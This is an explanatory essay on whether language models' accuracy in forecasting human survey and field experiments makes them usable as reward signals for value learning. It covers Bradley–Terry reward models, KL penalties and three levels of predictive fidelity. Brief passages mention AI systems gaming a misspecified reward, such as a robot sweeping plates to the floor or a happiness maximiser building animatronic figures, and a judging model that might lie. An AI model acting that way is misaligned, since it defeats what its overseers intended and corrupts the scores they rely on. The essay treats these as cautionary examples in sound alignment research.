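# What language models' skill at predicting human experiments implies for value learning

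## Reward signals and three ways to be right about people

In value learning, an AI system uses evidence such as people's choices or demonstrations to infer what they want, instead of receiving a goal that a programmer wrote. Engineers usually train one model to predict which of two outputs a person will prefer, then train a second model to produce outputs that the first one scores highly.

Large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, might make it possible to do this with fewer people. Social scientists now ask these models to fill in surveys and take part in experiments in place of human participants, and the simulated answers are often close to the real ones on average. A model that predicts people this well might seem to understand what they want, and so to be fit to supply the judgements used to train another AI. To assess that inference, we need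 to know how developers turn human choices into a reward and which of several meanings of "predicting people" applies.

### Why a system would have to infer its goal

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called the reward signal, and changes so as to get higher numbers in future. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward, but most tasks people want done have no such ready-made number. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is unclear how to define "clean" in those terms. A crude substitute, such as a point for every object that leaves the table, would reward the robot for sweeping the plates onto the floor.

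The gap between the written goal and the intended one becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) imagined a very capable machine given the task of ridding a human body of cancer cells without harming the patient. That goal does not rule out stealing resources or kidnapping test subjects. Soares also discussed the computer scientist Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal to train a program to recognise happiness from faces, voices and posture, then build a machine to maximise recognised happiness. Soares pointed out that the machine would score highest by making huge numbers of cheap animatronic figures that the program would classify as happy. Hibbard later accepted the objection. His program was meant to learn from examples, so learning part of a goal from data does not by itself remove the problem.

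The case for value learning is that writing the goal by hand looks even worse. Soares noted that nobody can write down a rule that picks out cats in a video, yet engineers can train a program to do it, and perhaps the same approach works for values. Rohin Shah's essay *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the most far-reaching form of the idea, in which an AI learns an explicit utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) from human behaviour and maximises it. A system with the right utility function could do better by people than they do for themselves, while one that copied them would at best match what they already do. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike and others, 2018) rests first on the assumption that machines can learn users' intentions. The paper's reasons are that most humans manage to learn what others want, and that machine learning copes well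 with fuzzy concepts if it has enough labelled examples.

Soares also pointed out that a system may work out what its makers intended and still not act on it. People understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, for example, but they use contraceptives anyway. So a developer needs both a source of knowledge about what people want and a mechanism that makes the system pursue it. In reinforcement learning, that mechanism is the reward signal.

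### From pairwise choices to a score

A system can learn what people want from demonstrations, by inferring which reward would explain how a person performs a task. This fails when people can recognize a good result but cannot produce it, so Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons instead. Their contractors watched pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, typically in three to five seconds. A neural network learned to predict reward from those picks, and a simulated robot trained to increase the predicted reward while the contractors compared new clips of its behaviour. The robot learned to do a backflip, a task with no obvious formula for the reward, from about an hour of human time. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) combined demonstrations with comparisons in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* and beat pure imitation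 in seven of nine games.

Language-model developers adopted the method, calling it reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert (2025) describes the standard recipe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers start with a language model that already follows instructions, have it write two answers to the same prompt, and ask a rater which is better. OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts for this stage of InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern. To build the reward model, developers then copy the language model and add a small layer that turns its internal state at the end of a text into a single number. These numbers are meaningless until the reward model is trained to match the raters' choices.

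The link between numbers and choices is a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model. If answers A and B have scores a and b, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is 0.73, so the model gives a 73 per cent probability that a rater will choose A. The penalty, or loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. It is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. After each comparison, training adjusts the network to lower the loss. A choice of A widens the gap between the scores a little, while a choice of B narrows it with a push about 2.7 times as strong, because the model had given B a lower probability. Over many thousands of comparisons,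 the network learns which features of a text go with being chosen.

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73 per cent. Christiano and colleagues compared this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other and the absolute level is a convention. For the same reason, a score of 2 does not mean two units of satisfaction, and the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says developers should not read the raw score as an absolute utility.

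The formula also determines the gap when raters disagree. If seven raters in ten prefer A, the best-fitting gap is ln(7/3), or about 0.85. If they split evenly, it is zero. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) describe one user who wants a formal reply and another who wants a casual one. A reward model shared by both users scores the two replies about equally and serves neither user.

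In the last stage the language model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers do not let this run freely. The quantity they maximise is

average score − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved, and β sets how much that movement costs. The size of β matters a great deal. Take a model that can only answer A or B, starts out giving each half the time, and faces the scores 2 and 1 from above. With β at 1, the best it can do is to answer A 73 per cent of the time, which happens to match the raters. With β at 0.1 it answers A more than 99.99 per cent of the time, although the reward model still estimates that raters would choose B in 27 comparisons out of 100. Optimisation turns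 a modest difference in predicted preference into a nearly absolute rule. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective", and the distance penalty is there because of that.

The choices in this procedure don't have to come from a human. A developer could give a language model a persona (a description of a person), ask it to choose between A and B as that person would, and feed the result into the same formula. The developer could also skip the formula and ask the simulated person for a score. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) observe in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* that researchers are already replacing human annotators with synthetic data and with language models as judges. When a simulated person supplies the choices or scores, the quality of the reward depends on how closely that person resembles a real one.

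### Averages, distributions and individuals

The study that has drawn the most attention here is *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, led by the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar and published in *Nature*. In it, GPT-4 forecast the average results of survey experiments about as accurately as pooled human forecasts did. That finding concerns averages, and *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) distinguishes three levels at which simulated answers can be right.

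The lowest level is item-mean fidelity, which requires a simulation's average answer to each question to match the item mean, the average human answer to that question. Distributional fidelity also requires the simulated answers to have the same spread and shape around that average as human answers. Individual fidelity also requires each person's simulated answer to differ from the average as that person's own answer does.

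To illustrate the difference, suppose three residents of a town each rate their support for three proposals from 0 to 100.

| | Plant more trees | Close the centre to cars | Raise parking charges | Person's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 | 40 | 20 | 50 |
| Ben | 80 | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| Chloe | 70 | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| Item mean | 80 | 50 | 20 | 50 |

A predictor that uses only the bottom row of the table predicts 80, 50 and 20 for every resident. Its nine predictions have a correlation of 0.95 with the real answers and miss by an average of under seven points, which looks excellent on most scales of accuracy. The correlation is high because 90 per cent of the variation in the table lies between the questions, and the predictor captures differences such as everybody liking trees more than parking charges. But it predicts the same number for all three residents on each question, so its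 predictions don't show that Ben leans towards closing the centre to cars and Ana leans against. An assistant acting for either of them on that proposal would have no information about how that person's view differs from the others'.

A second predictor also gets the spread right. It predicts Chloe's answers for Ana, Ana's for Ben, and Ben's for Chloe. Every column contains exactly the right three numbers, so the predictor's distributional fidelity is perfect. The correlation between prediction and answer is still 0.85 across all nine answers, but it is −0.5 within each column. The average error is about 13 points, larger than the first predictor's, so a predictor can match the distribution better while predicting each person's answers worse.

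The last column of the table shows that all three residents average 50. None is more agreeable overall than the others, so knowing each person's general tendency would not help a predictor. The residents differ in how they respond to particular proposals. Ahn and colleagues call the stable part of this difference the person-by-item signal; their example is someone who, compared with most people, likes jazz but dislikes cilantro. A single round of answers cannot show whether Ben would say 60 again next month, and only asking again can separate a lasting preference from a passing mood.

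Experiments mostly operate at the lowest of these levels. A treatment effect is the difference in average response between people who saw one version of an experiment and people who saw another. Suppose a second group of residents reads that shop takings rose in towns that closed their centres to cars, and their average support is 60 instead of 50. The treatment effect is 10 points. A predictor that gives 50 for everyone in the first group and 60 for everyone in the second gets the effect exactly right without any information about individual residents. The *Nature* study obtained its forecasts this way, by simulating answers to each version and comparing them.

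This also happens with real people. Some researchers build digital twins, language models that receive detailed data about one real person and answer as that person. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports an experiment on framing, the effect of wording on choice. The standardised effect was 0.94 among the twins and 0.76 among the humans, which is fairly close, but within each version of the wording, the correlation between the twins' answers and those of their own humans was 0.003.

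Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) divide accuracy differently in *Beyond the Mean*. They keep distributions and individuals, but their third kind is relations between variables, such as whether education predicts belief in false claims as strongly among simulated respondents as among real ones. Like Ahn and colleagues, they warn that a method can do well on one kind of accuracy and fail on another. The division by Ahn and colleagues is more useful for reward signals because it isolates what a system would need to know about the particular person it serves. Of the 52 empirical papers Ahn and colleagues reviewed that used simulated answers, 35 checked only item means, and only six tested for that knowledge by comparing predictions with each participant's answers across several questions.

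### What the argument has to establish

The argument from forecasting skill to a trustworthy reward signal has three steps, and each could fail even if the other two held. The step from averages to individuals holds only if a model that predicts the bottom row of the table can also predict the rows for Ana, Ben and Chloe. A personal assistant would need this step, but an AI that sets policy for the whole town might not.

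Inferring values from choices requires that what a person picks, or would pick, reveals what the person wants. But raters choose in haste, and people buy things they regret. Many researchers make this inference without discussing it. Of the 94 papers on value alignment that Ahmed and colleagues examined, most never define values and use preferences in their place.

Researchers test a predictor on questions that people have chosen. A predictor that serves as a reward model has to score whatever the system in training produces, and training repeatedly shifts that system towards the outputs that score highest. The reward model's predictions have to stay accurate for those outputs too, including ones that no person has judged.

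## What models can forecast about experiments

Language models are better at predicting which treatment in an experiment will have the largest effect than at predicting how large that effect will be. This matters for reward signals because reinforcement learning depends on the sizes of scores as well as their order.

### Silicon samples before the *Nature* study

Researchers have used language models in place of survey participants for only a few years. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) cites two early papers from 2023. Argyle and colleagues used language models to simulate human samples, and Horton treated the models as simulated economic agents. In the same year, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai ran four "Turing experiments", in which a model generates the responses of many invented participants. The experiments came from behavioural economics,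 psycholinguistics, social psychology and collective intelligence. According to *Simulating Public Opinion*, larger models often behaved more like people, but Aher and colleagues warned that the training data might have contaminated the results. Researchers now call a set of model-generated answers a silicon sample.

Cui, Li and Zhou (2025) reran 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4. *The AI interviewer* reports that they recovered 76 per cent of the main effects but only 47 per cent of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) points out that GPT-4 also produced statistically significant effects in many cases where the original experiment had found none. A model that tends to find effects everywhere will recover most of the real ones, so the 76 per cent is less impressive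 than it looks.

By late 2026 silicon sampling had attracted several start-ups and hundreds of papers, but in *Frontiers in Making up People* the computer scientist Recht (2026) still could not see why anyone thought it a good idea. Recht's doubt rests on a distinction between measurements and forecasts. A measurement has to be tied to something that exists and can be quantified, and Recht finds "the percentage of likely voters who would vote for a candidate today" rather hazy. A forecast predicts a number that will turn up later, and Recht does not object to using a model for that, because predicting an election doesn't require talking to voters. The *Nature* study by Ashokkumar and colleagues used silicon samples as forecasts, with each simulation predicting an effect that could be checked against an experiment on real people.

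### Seventy experiments and GPT-4

Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples in the United States, with 119,330 participants and 469 treatment effects. The original researchers had preregistered all 70, recording their plans before they collected data. Preregistration makes it harder to report only the comparisons that came out well, so the archive is a fairer test of forecasts than a collection of published successes.

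Each simulation starts with the persona of a hypothetical American, and the personas together stand in for a representative sample of the population. GPT-4 receives a persona, the material that participants in one version of the experiment saw, and the survey question they answered. It estimates how that person would respond. The researchers repeat this for many personas and every version of the experiment, then subtract one version's average answer from another's.

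Suppose an experiment tests whether a short article raises support for a carbon tax on a seven-point scale. Simulated support averages 4.9 with the article and 4.5 without it, so the predicted effect is 0.4 points. Among real participants, the averages are 4.0 and 3.8, so the true effect is 0.2 points. The simulation overstates support by 0.7 points without the article, but the subtraction removes that error because it occurs in both versions. A model can therefore misjudge how much people like a policy and still predict fairly well how an article will change their opinion.

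*When simulations look right but causal effects go wrong* (2026) reports a test of GPT, Claude and Gemini models on 11 interventions. Models that reproduced the pattern of people's answers well did not reliably get the effects of the interventions right. Good results on an ordinary opinion survey are thus a poor guide to how a model will do on an experiment.

In the *Nature* study, GPT-4's predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones. Shao and colleagues reanalysed the predictions that Ashokkumar and colleagues released and found a correlation of 0.81 across 156 comparisons with a stated hypothesis. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, had reported a correlation of 0.85 for a slightly different archive of 476 effects and 105,165 participants.

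GPT-4 roughly matched the pooled human forecasts, which are fairly hard to match because averaging people's guesses partly cancels their individual errors. In a commentary on the study, Steve Bickley, of the School of Economics and Finance at QUT in Australia, noted that combining GPT-4's predictions with the human ones produced the best forecasts. Averaging two forecasts that make the same mistakes gains nothing, so GPT-4 must have made partly different errors from the people and wasn't just reproducing their forecasts.

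Human experts do not clearly forecast experimental results better than GPT-4. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and 119 human experts to forecast the findings of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation between forecast and observed effect sizes was 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.87 for the pooled experts and 0.07 for the earlier model, GPT-3.5. These figures come from a single experiment, so they are weak evidence about experts in general, but the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is hard to attribute to chance.

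Comparisons with a single person are much easier to win. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026), economists gave GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. A model could do this by knowing only which story is more popular. If 70 per cent of people prefer one life, a predictor that always names it is right 70 per cent of the time. Two people picked at random agree only 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), because either of them may be in the minority. The result is good evidence that GPT-5.4 knows what most people would choose, but it doesn't show whether the model could identify the people who would choose differently.

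Accuracy in the *Nature* study was broadly good across demographic groups, though Bickley reports some differences that favoured white and Republican samples. A reward built from these forecasts would be somewhat less accurate for other groups. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a Pew Research Center report, also found that synthetic survey respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic subgroups. This finding concerns ordinary survey answers and may not carry over to treatment effects, but it suggests that a model given a persona may rely too heavily on what it has learned about people of that description.

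### Recall or generalisation

GPT-4's training text presumably included a good deal of social science, so an accurate forecast might simply repeat a result from that text. To test this, Ashokkumar and colleagues separately analyzed the studies that had not been published or publicly posted by the time GPT-4's training data ended. In the working paper, the correlation was 0.90 for these studies, against 0.85 for the whole archive. If GPT-4 had mostly been retrieving answers, it should have been less accurate on the unpublished studies.

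The researchers also obtained high correlations from prominent open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. These results are useful partly because a downloaded model doesn't change, so others can repeat the study. Bickley points out that a company can change or retire a proprietary model without notice, after which nobody can rerun the study. The open-weight models' training data may still have included the papers, so these results are weaker evidence against recall than the results on unpublished studies.

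A model may have seen a result before its training cut-off even if the paper came out later, because researchers present results at conferences and describe them on their websites long before a paper appears. Vivalt did the most to address this problem, using economics papers first released in 2026, after the reported cut-offs of the models that forecast their results, and giving the models no web access. Vivalt also searched for earlier disclosures in talks, abstracts and news reports, and excluded any paper with one. The models had to report any result they recalled. They recalled some results from the excluded papers, which shows that this check can work, and none from the 39 papers that remained.

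Vivalt then removed the most accurately forecast papers, up to about half of the sample. A leaked result would produce an unusually accurate forecast, so any leaks should be concentrated among these papers. Every model still beat the benchmark on the rest. This is a severe test because it also removes accurate forecasts that didn't depend on leaks.

A model can also recognise an experiment without being able to reproduce its result. Shao and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5.5, a 2026 model from Anthropic, to simulate an experiment in which Americans learned that 79 per cent of their compatriots think people in the country should try to fight global warming. Sonnet recognised the experiment in all 20 attempts, but it never reproduced the published percentage when the researchers asked for it in their formal test. Recognition alone is therefore weak evidence that a forecast is contaminated.

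New questions provide another check. In August 2026, TechRadar's *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer personality questions* described research in which GPT-4 predicted the pattern of a group's answers months before anyone had given them. Some of the questions concerned personality traits that GPT-4 had invented from a Bosch oven manual, so no training text can have contained people's answers to them. However, inventing the traits may have made it easier for GPT-4 to predict how the answers would relate to each other.

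The evidence hardest to reconcile with the optimistic reading comes from small changes to familiar material. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research. The models' ratings then resembled human ratings significantly less than before, though the size of the drop varied by model. The researchers had expected something like this from machine-learning research, because a model fits its training examples and nothing guarantees that it will extend them to new cases as a person would.

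These findings are compatible with the success on unpublished studies. Social scientists write most new survey experiments in a familiar style about familiar topics, so a model can learn how people respond to them without having seen the particular study. Schröder and colleagues chose their changes to probe where a model and a person might respond differently. GPT-4 does seem to generalise, but within the range of questions that researchers normally ask, and a reward model has to work outside that range.

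Further training on human data (fine-tuning) might widen that range. In 2025, Binz and colleagues released Centaur, a language model fine-tuned to simulate the participants in psychology experiments. Its makers do not propose replacing all human participants with it. Schröder and colleagues think that even the more modest hope, that such models can approximate the average human response to a text, may be too optimistic, and they advise researchers to check the match between model and people for each new experiment. If researchers have to do that every time, the model saves them much less work than its makers hope.

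Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) report more encouraging results in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*. They fine-tuned models on individual answers from SocSci210, a dataset they built from 210 openly available experiments, with 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants. On studies absent from the fine-tuning data, the predictions of their strongest model, Socrates-Qwen-14B, were 36 per cent better aligned with the distribution of human responses. Training on some experiments therefore does help models predict others, though this result doesn't establish whether predictions for individual participants also improve.

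### Megastudies, field experiments and economic trials

Survey experiments suit language models because the treatment is usually a text and the outcome is usually an answer to a written question. Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested predictions on a secondary archive of 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that test many interventions side by side. The correlations were lower there but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters.

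The megastudies were about as hard for the experts as for the model, so part of the difficulty may lie in the design. The interventions in a megastudy are typically meant to change the same outcome, and researchers picked each one because it looked promising. An archive of 70 unrelated experiments contains strong and weak treatments on many subjects, so a forecaster can get a good correlation by telling the obviously strong from the obviously weak. Ranking 20 plausible ways of getting people to do one thing takes finer judgement. This matters for reward models because, in the later stages of training, they have to tell apart many decent answers to one prompt, which is more like forecasting a megastudy.

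Field experiments measure what people do in ordinary life, not just how they answer questionnaires. Chen and colleagues built an automated procedure that predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments with about 78 per cent accuracy, according to *The AI interviewer*. *Simulating Public Opinion* reports roughly the same accuracy for a collection of 319 field experiments, though GPT-4 did worse on studies of gender and on studies outside Western countries. Neither figure is strictly comparable with the correlations from survey experiments. GPT-4 was choosing between possible outcomes, which is easier than predicting the size of an effect, and the experiments had already been published, so memorization may have helped.

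Vivalt's test of newer models is more informative. Economists usually register a trial before running it, with a description of the treatment and the outcomes they will measure. Vivalt gave models these descriptions and asked for a numerical forecast of each effect. For example, models had to forecast how much a group of treatments in a pricing experiment would change the probability that a shop visitor made a purchase. The screened sample contained 1,459 questions from 36 papers, nearly all on randomised trials. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had the latest cut-off date, was eligible for 862 questions from 21 papers.

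Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations. On a test whose scores have a standard deviation of 100 points, that would be about five points. Most real effects in economics are small, though, so even a forecaster who always predicted no effect would usually be close. The fairer measure is the mean squared error, which averages the squares of the misses and so punishes large ones heavily:

| Forecast, for papers released from May 2026 | Mean squared error |
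|---|---|
| Always predict zero | 0.040 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.024 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.023 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.023 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |

Astra's error was about 47 per cent lower than the error from always predicting zero. Most of the improvement over GPT-5.1 came with GPT-5.5, and the newer models have similar errors. Some of the remaining error comes from noise in the trials' measurements of effects. Vivalt could estimate that noise for 538 of the questions, and after subtracting it Astra's error was 0.015.

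The models were also reasonably good at estimating their own uncertainty. Vivalt asked each model for a range that should contain the result 80 per cent of the time. For five of the six models, the range contained the result between 75 and 83 per cent of the time, but GPT-5.1's ranges were too narrow and contained it only 65 per cent of the time. Wider ranges generally went with larger errors. A developer might use this by having a reward model send the cases it is unsure about to a human.

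These figures may overstate how well models predict experiments in general, because Vivalt could score only outcomes that the registration described clearly and the paper reported in a matching form. Well-described trials may be the easiest to predict, and forecasts did tend to be better when descriptions were longer. Vivalt compared the models with statistical rules, not human forecasters, so it is unknown how economists would have done on the same questions.

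The models in this test read the plan of a trial and predicted its average effect, as an experienced economist might, without simulating anyone. Their accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model could simulate an individual well.

### The right order and the wrong size

GPT-4's simulated effects in the *Nature* study were systematically too large, by a factor of around two according to Bickley. Predictions can be this far off and still correlate strongly with the measured effects, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. We can illustrate this by adding three other messages to the earlier example, in which reading about shop takings raised support for closing the town centre to cars by 10 points.

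| Message | Real effect | Forecast | Error of the forecast | Error of predicting zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop takings rose | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Air became cleaner | 6 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Accidents fell | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Streets became quieter | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The forecasts have a correlation of 1 with the real effects and rank the messages correctly, so a campaigner could use them to pick the most persuasive message. But each forecast is off by as much as a forecast of zero would be. If the council had a budget for only one message and needed a 15-point rise to win a vote, it would go ahead based on the forecast and lose the vote.

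GPT-4's actual record is similar. Shao and colleagues found that its raw predictions had a mean squared error only 10 per cent lower than that of always predicting zero. They then rescaled the predictions for each study using a correction calculated from the other studies. This increased the reduction in error from 10 to 66 per cent, which means that nearly all of the useful information was already in the raw predictions, but on the wrong scale.

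They also counted how often GPT-4's predictions passed a formal test of equivalence with the human results, which required the error and its margin of uncertainty to stay within 0.2 standard deviations. GPT-4's raw predictions passed on 58 of the 156 comparisons, while a constant prediction of zero passed on 72. Many human effects are so small that a prediction of zero matches them, so passing this test is no evidence that a simulation responds to the treatment. However, sixteen of GPT-4's passes came on comparisons where zero failed. A simulation that produced only noise would have managed one or two, so GPT-4 does respond to what participants read. The total number of results it "replicated" would not establish this, and anyone who quotes that number ought to include the figure for zero.

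Some newer models do not double the effects they forecast. In Vivalt's data, the line that best fits results to forecasts has a slope of between 0.86 and 0.90 for Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Astra. A slope of 1 would mean that forecasts were neither too spread out nor too bunched, and a forecaster who doubled every effect would get 0.5. It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from better models, how much from asking directly for an effect instead of simulating participants, and how much from the different kinds of experiment in the two studies.

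Shao and colleagues simulated participants with a recent model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and its errors were underestimates. In addition to the American experiment on global warming, with 4,003 respondents, they reconstructed one with 3,361 people in 11 countries. They built each persona from a real respondent's answers before the treatment, then had Sonnet answer as that person with and without the information about other people's views. Sonnet showed no sign of overestimating the effect on people's stated intentions, such as whether they would talk about climate change. It passed three of the four equivalence tests, but a prediction of zero effect passed all four. The treatment changed real respondents' beliefs about what others think by 0.351 standard deviations, but changed the simulated respondents' beliefs by only 0.065. Halving every simulated effect, a correction one might draw from the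 *Nature* study, would have made this estimate less accurate.

An error of scale in a reward signal does no harm if a developer just asks a simulated person to score ten answers and keeps the highest, because doubling all ten scores doesn't change which is highest. It does matter in reinforcement learning with a distance penalty, where a larger gap between two answers' scores makes training favour the higher-scoring one more strongly. In the earlier example, with β at 1, the trained model gave answer A 73 per cent of the time when the scores were 2 and 1, and would give it 88 per cent of the time if they were doubled to 4 and 2. Doubling the scores has the same effect as halving β, so a developer who knows about the exaggeration can cancel it by doubling β.

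Simulated choices can also introduce exaggeration. Smith found that synthetic respondents make some answers look nearly universal when they are not. If 70 per cent of real raters prefer answer A to answer B, the gap in scores is ln(70/30), or about 0.85. If 95 per cent of simulated raters prefer A, the gap is ln(95/5), or about 2.94, roughly three and a half times as large. With β at 1, a model trained on the simulated choices would give answer A 95 per cent of the time instead of 70. The simulated raters identify the majority preference correctly, but the model would rarely give the answer that 30 per cent of real raters prefer.

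The harm is greater when a reward combines competing effects and the simulation exaggerates only one of them. If users of an assistant gain 3 points of satisfaction from a more detailed answer and lose 4 from having to read it, the net effect is −1 and the detail is a mistake. A simulation that doubles the gain and gets the loss right puts the net effect at +2, and training will make the answers longer. Doubling β slows this change but doesn't alter its direction. The developer might not notice the error by checking each effect separately, because the simulation could rank every answer correctly for both detail and the burden of reading it while weighting the two wrongly. Only real users' judgements of the two together would reveal the error.

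## The case that models already hold a usable account of human values

A reward that overvalues detail will make an assistant long-winded, but much of the early writing on value learning was about disasters. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that language models have weakened one of the main reasons for expecting such disasters. Barnett, who later co-founded the AI company Mechanize, thinks a developer can now get a usable judgement of which outcomes are good by asking a model.

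### From a careless wish to a function that answers questions

The best-known statement of the older worry is *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a 2007 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky imagined a device that brings about whatever outcome its owner specifies. The owner's mother is trapped in a burning building. The owner wishes for her to be far from the building's centre, and the device throws her out of the building. Even if the owner also wishes for her to be alive, she could survive with terrible burns. To rule out every bad outcome, the owner would have to specify everything that matters to people in a rescue. Soares, also of MIRI, made a similar point in a 2017 talk using the Disney film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. The order left out everything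 else Mickey wanted, such as a dry floor.

MIRI called this the value identification problem, meaning the problem of how to pick out valuable outcomes for an advanced AI. On Barnett's reading, MIRI expected two tasks to be hard. The first was to specify a function that returns how good an outcome is, about as reliably as an ordinary person would. The second was to make an AI care about maximising that function. Barnett claims progress only on the first. He thought GPT-4 was probably on the way to solving it about as well as humans do, because it usually gives sensible answers to ethical questions and does what users mean even when they put it badly.

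Soares wrote in his paper on value learning that "safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task". Barnett responds that GPT-4 is already pretty good at it. A language model that forecasts how people will answer a survey is a model of humans in the relevant sense, so this disagreement applies directly to the forecasting results.

Barnett insists that his claim is different from saying that GPT-4 understands human values. An AI might know exactly what people want and still be useless to a developer who needs to specify a goal, because it could lie or say nothing. A function, by contrast, has to return a value for any outcome the developer puts in. Suppose a developer is training an assistant to tidy inboxes, and the assistant proposes deleting every message more than a month old. The developer's code sends the plan to a language model, asks for a score from 0 to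 100, and gets back 5. A plan to archive old newsletters gets 85. The developer can use these scores immediately for reinforcement learning, without anyone having to write down why people keep old messages.

The distinction is good, but being able to query the function doesn't make its output correct. A deceptive or inaccurate model also returns numbers, so somebody has to compare its answers with what people think.

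### What forecasting adds to the case

Barnett's 2023 evidence came largely from conversations with GPT-4. It is fairly weak, partly because developers train chatbots on the choices of raters who favour decent-sounding answers, and partly because the person reading the answers decides whether they are reasonable. The later forecasting studies provide a stricter check. Ashokkumar and colleagues compared GPT-4's predictions with the responses of real participants, which didn't depend on how wise the model sounded. A model that had learned only to express admirable opinions would predict badly whenever an admirable message had no effect on its readers.

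However, a treatment effect is a change, and a value function also has to get levels right. The overstated support in the carbon-tax example cancelled out of the predicted effect, but it would not cancel out if a developer asked the model whether people prefer the tax or a ban on petrol cars. A model can therefore predict treatment effects well and still make large errors about which policies people like.

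*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) comes closer to the evidence Barnett needs, because it tested whether models could predict the level of Americans' average ratings of everyday behaviour in various settings. GPT-4.5's predictions accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in those averages, and it was more accurate than nearly all individual humans. GPT-5 accounted for 91 per cent, so it tracked the differences between behaviours better than GPT-4.5, but its predictions were further from the actual ratings on average.

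Models, then, can predict what people in general think about everyday norms roughly as well as a person can. Their errors were systematic, though, so a developer could not remove them by averaging many answers from the same model.

### How good the judgement has to be

Some of MIRI's writing seems to set a much higher standard. Under Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition, for instance, an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Barnett reads this as an ideal to aim for, not the minimum for survival, which Yudkowsky has elsewhere described as an AI that doesn't "disassemble literally everyone". He also notes that the wish in the burning building fails because it leaves out judgements the owner would make easily, so an ordinary person's judgement would have been enough to rescue the mother.

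Predicting individuals' views from averages is much easier when the aim is to avoid disasters. If 99 per cent of people would reject an outcome, a predictor that always gives the majority choice is wrong about only one person in 100. Ana and Ben disagree about closing the town centre to cars, but neither wants the centre to burn down. A model that has learned only the average view can predict that for both of them. So although poor forecasts of individuals are a serious problem for a personal assistant, they do little damage to Barnett's argument.

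Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that broad agreement with human values is enough for a very powerful system. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine a superintelligence that has every human value except a liking for novelty. It finds the best possible day and repeats it forever. They don't expect this outcome, but they use it to argue that an AI with most of our values could still produce a terrible future. They also describe an AI that keeps governing people by the values of the 2020s, however much those people change. Forecasts used as a value function could have the same problem, since a model trained on today's responses predicts what people today will approve of.

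How good a model's account of human values needs to be seems to depend on whether people can still correct the system. If they can retrain an assistant when they notice a problem, a function that reliably recognises disasters is very useful. A missing value matters far more in a system that nobody can change afterwards.

### A first guess that evidence can improve

Roger Dearnaley's version of the argument requires less of the language model, because the AI keeps learning. In *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment*, Dearnaley discusses value learners, which are AIs that aim at what people want, treat their estimate of it as uncertain, and revise that estimate as evidence comes in. A value learner needs a prior, an initial set of probabilities to revise. Dearnaley would take the prior from a language model, which already contains a great deal of detail about what people like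 and how they want others to treat them.

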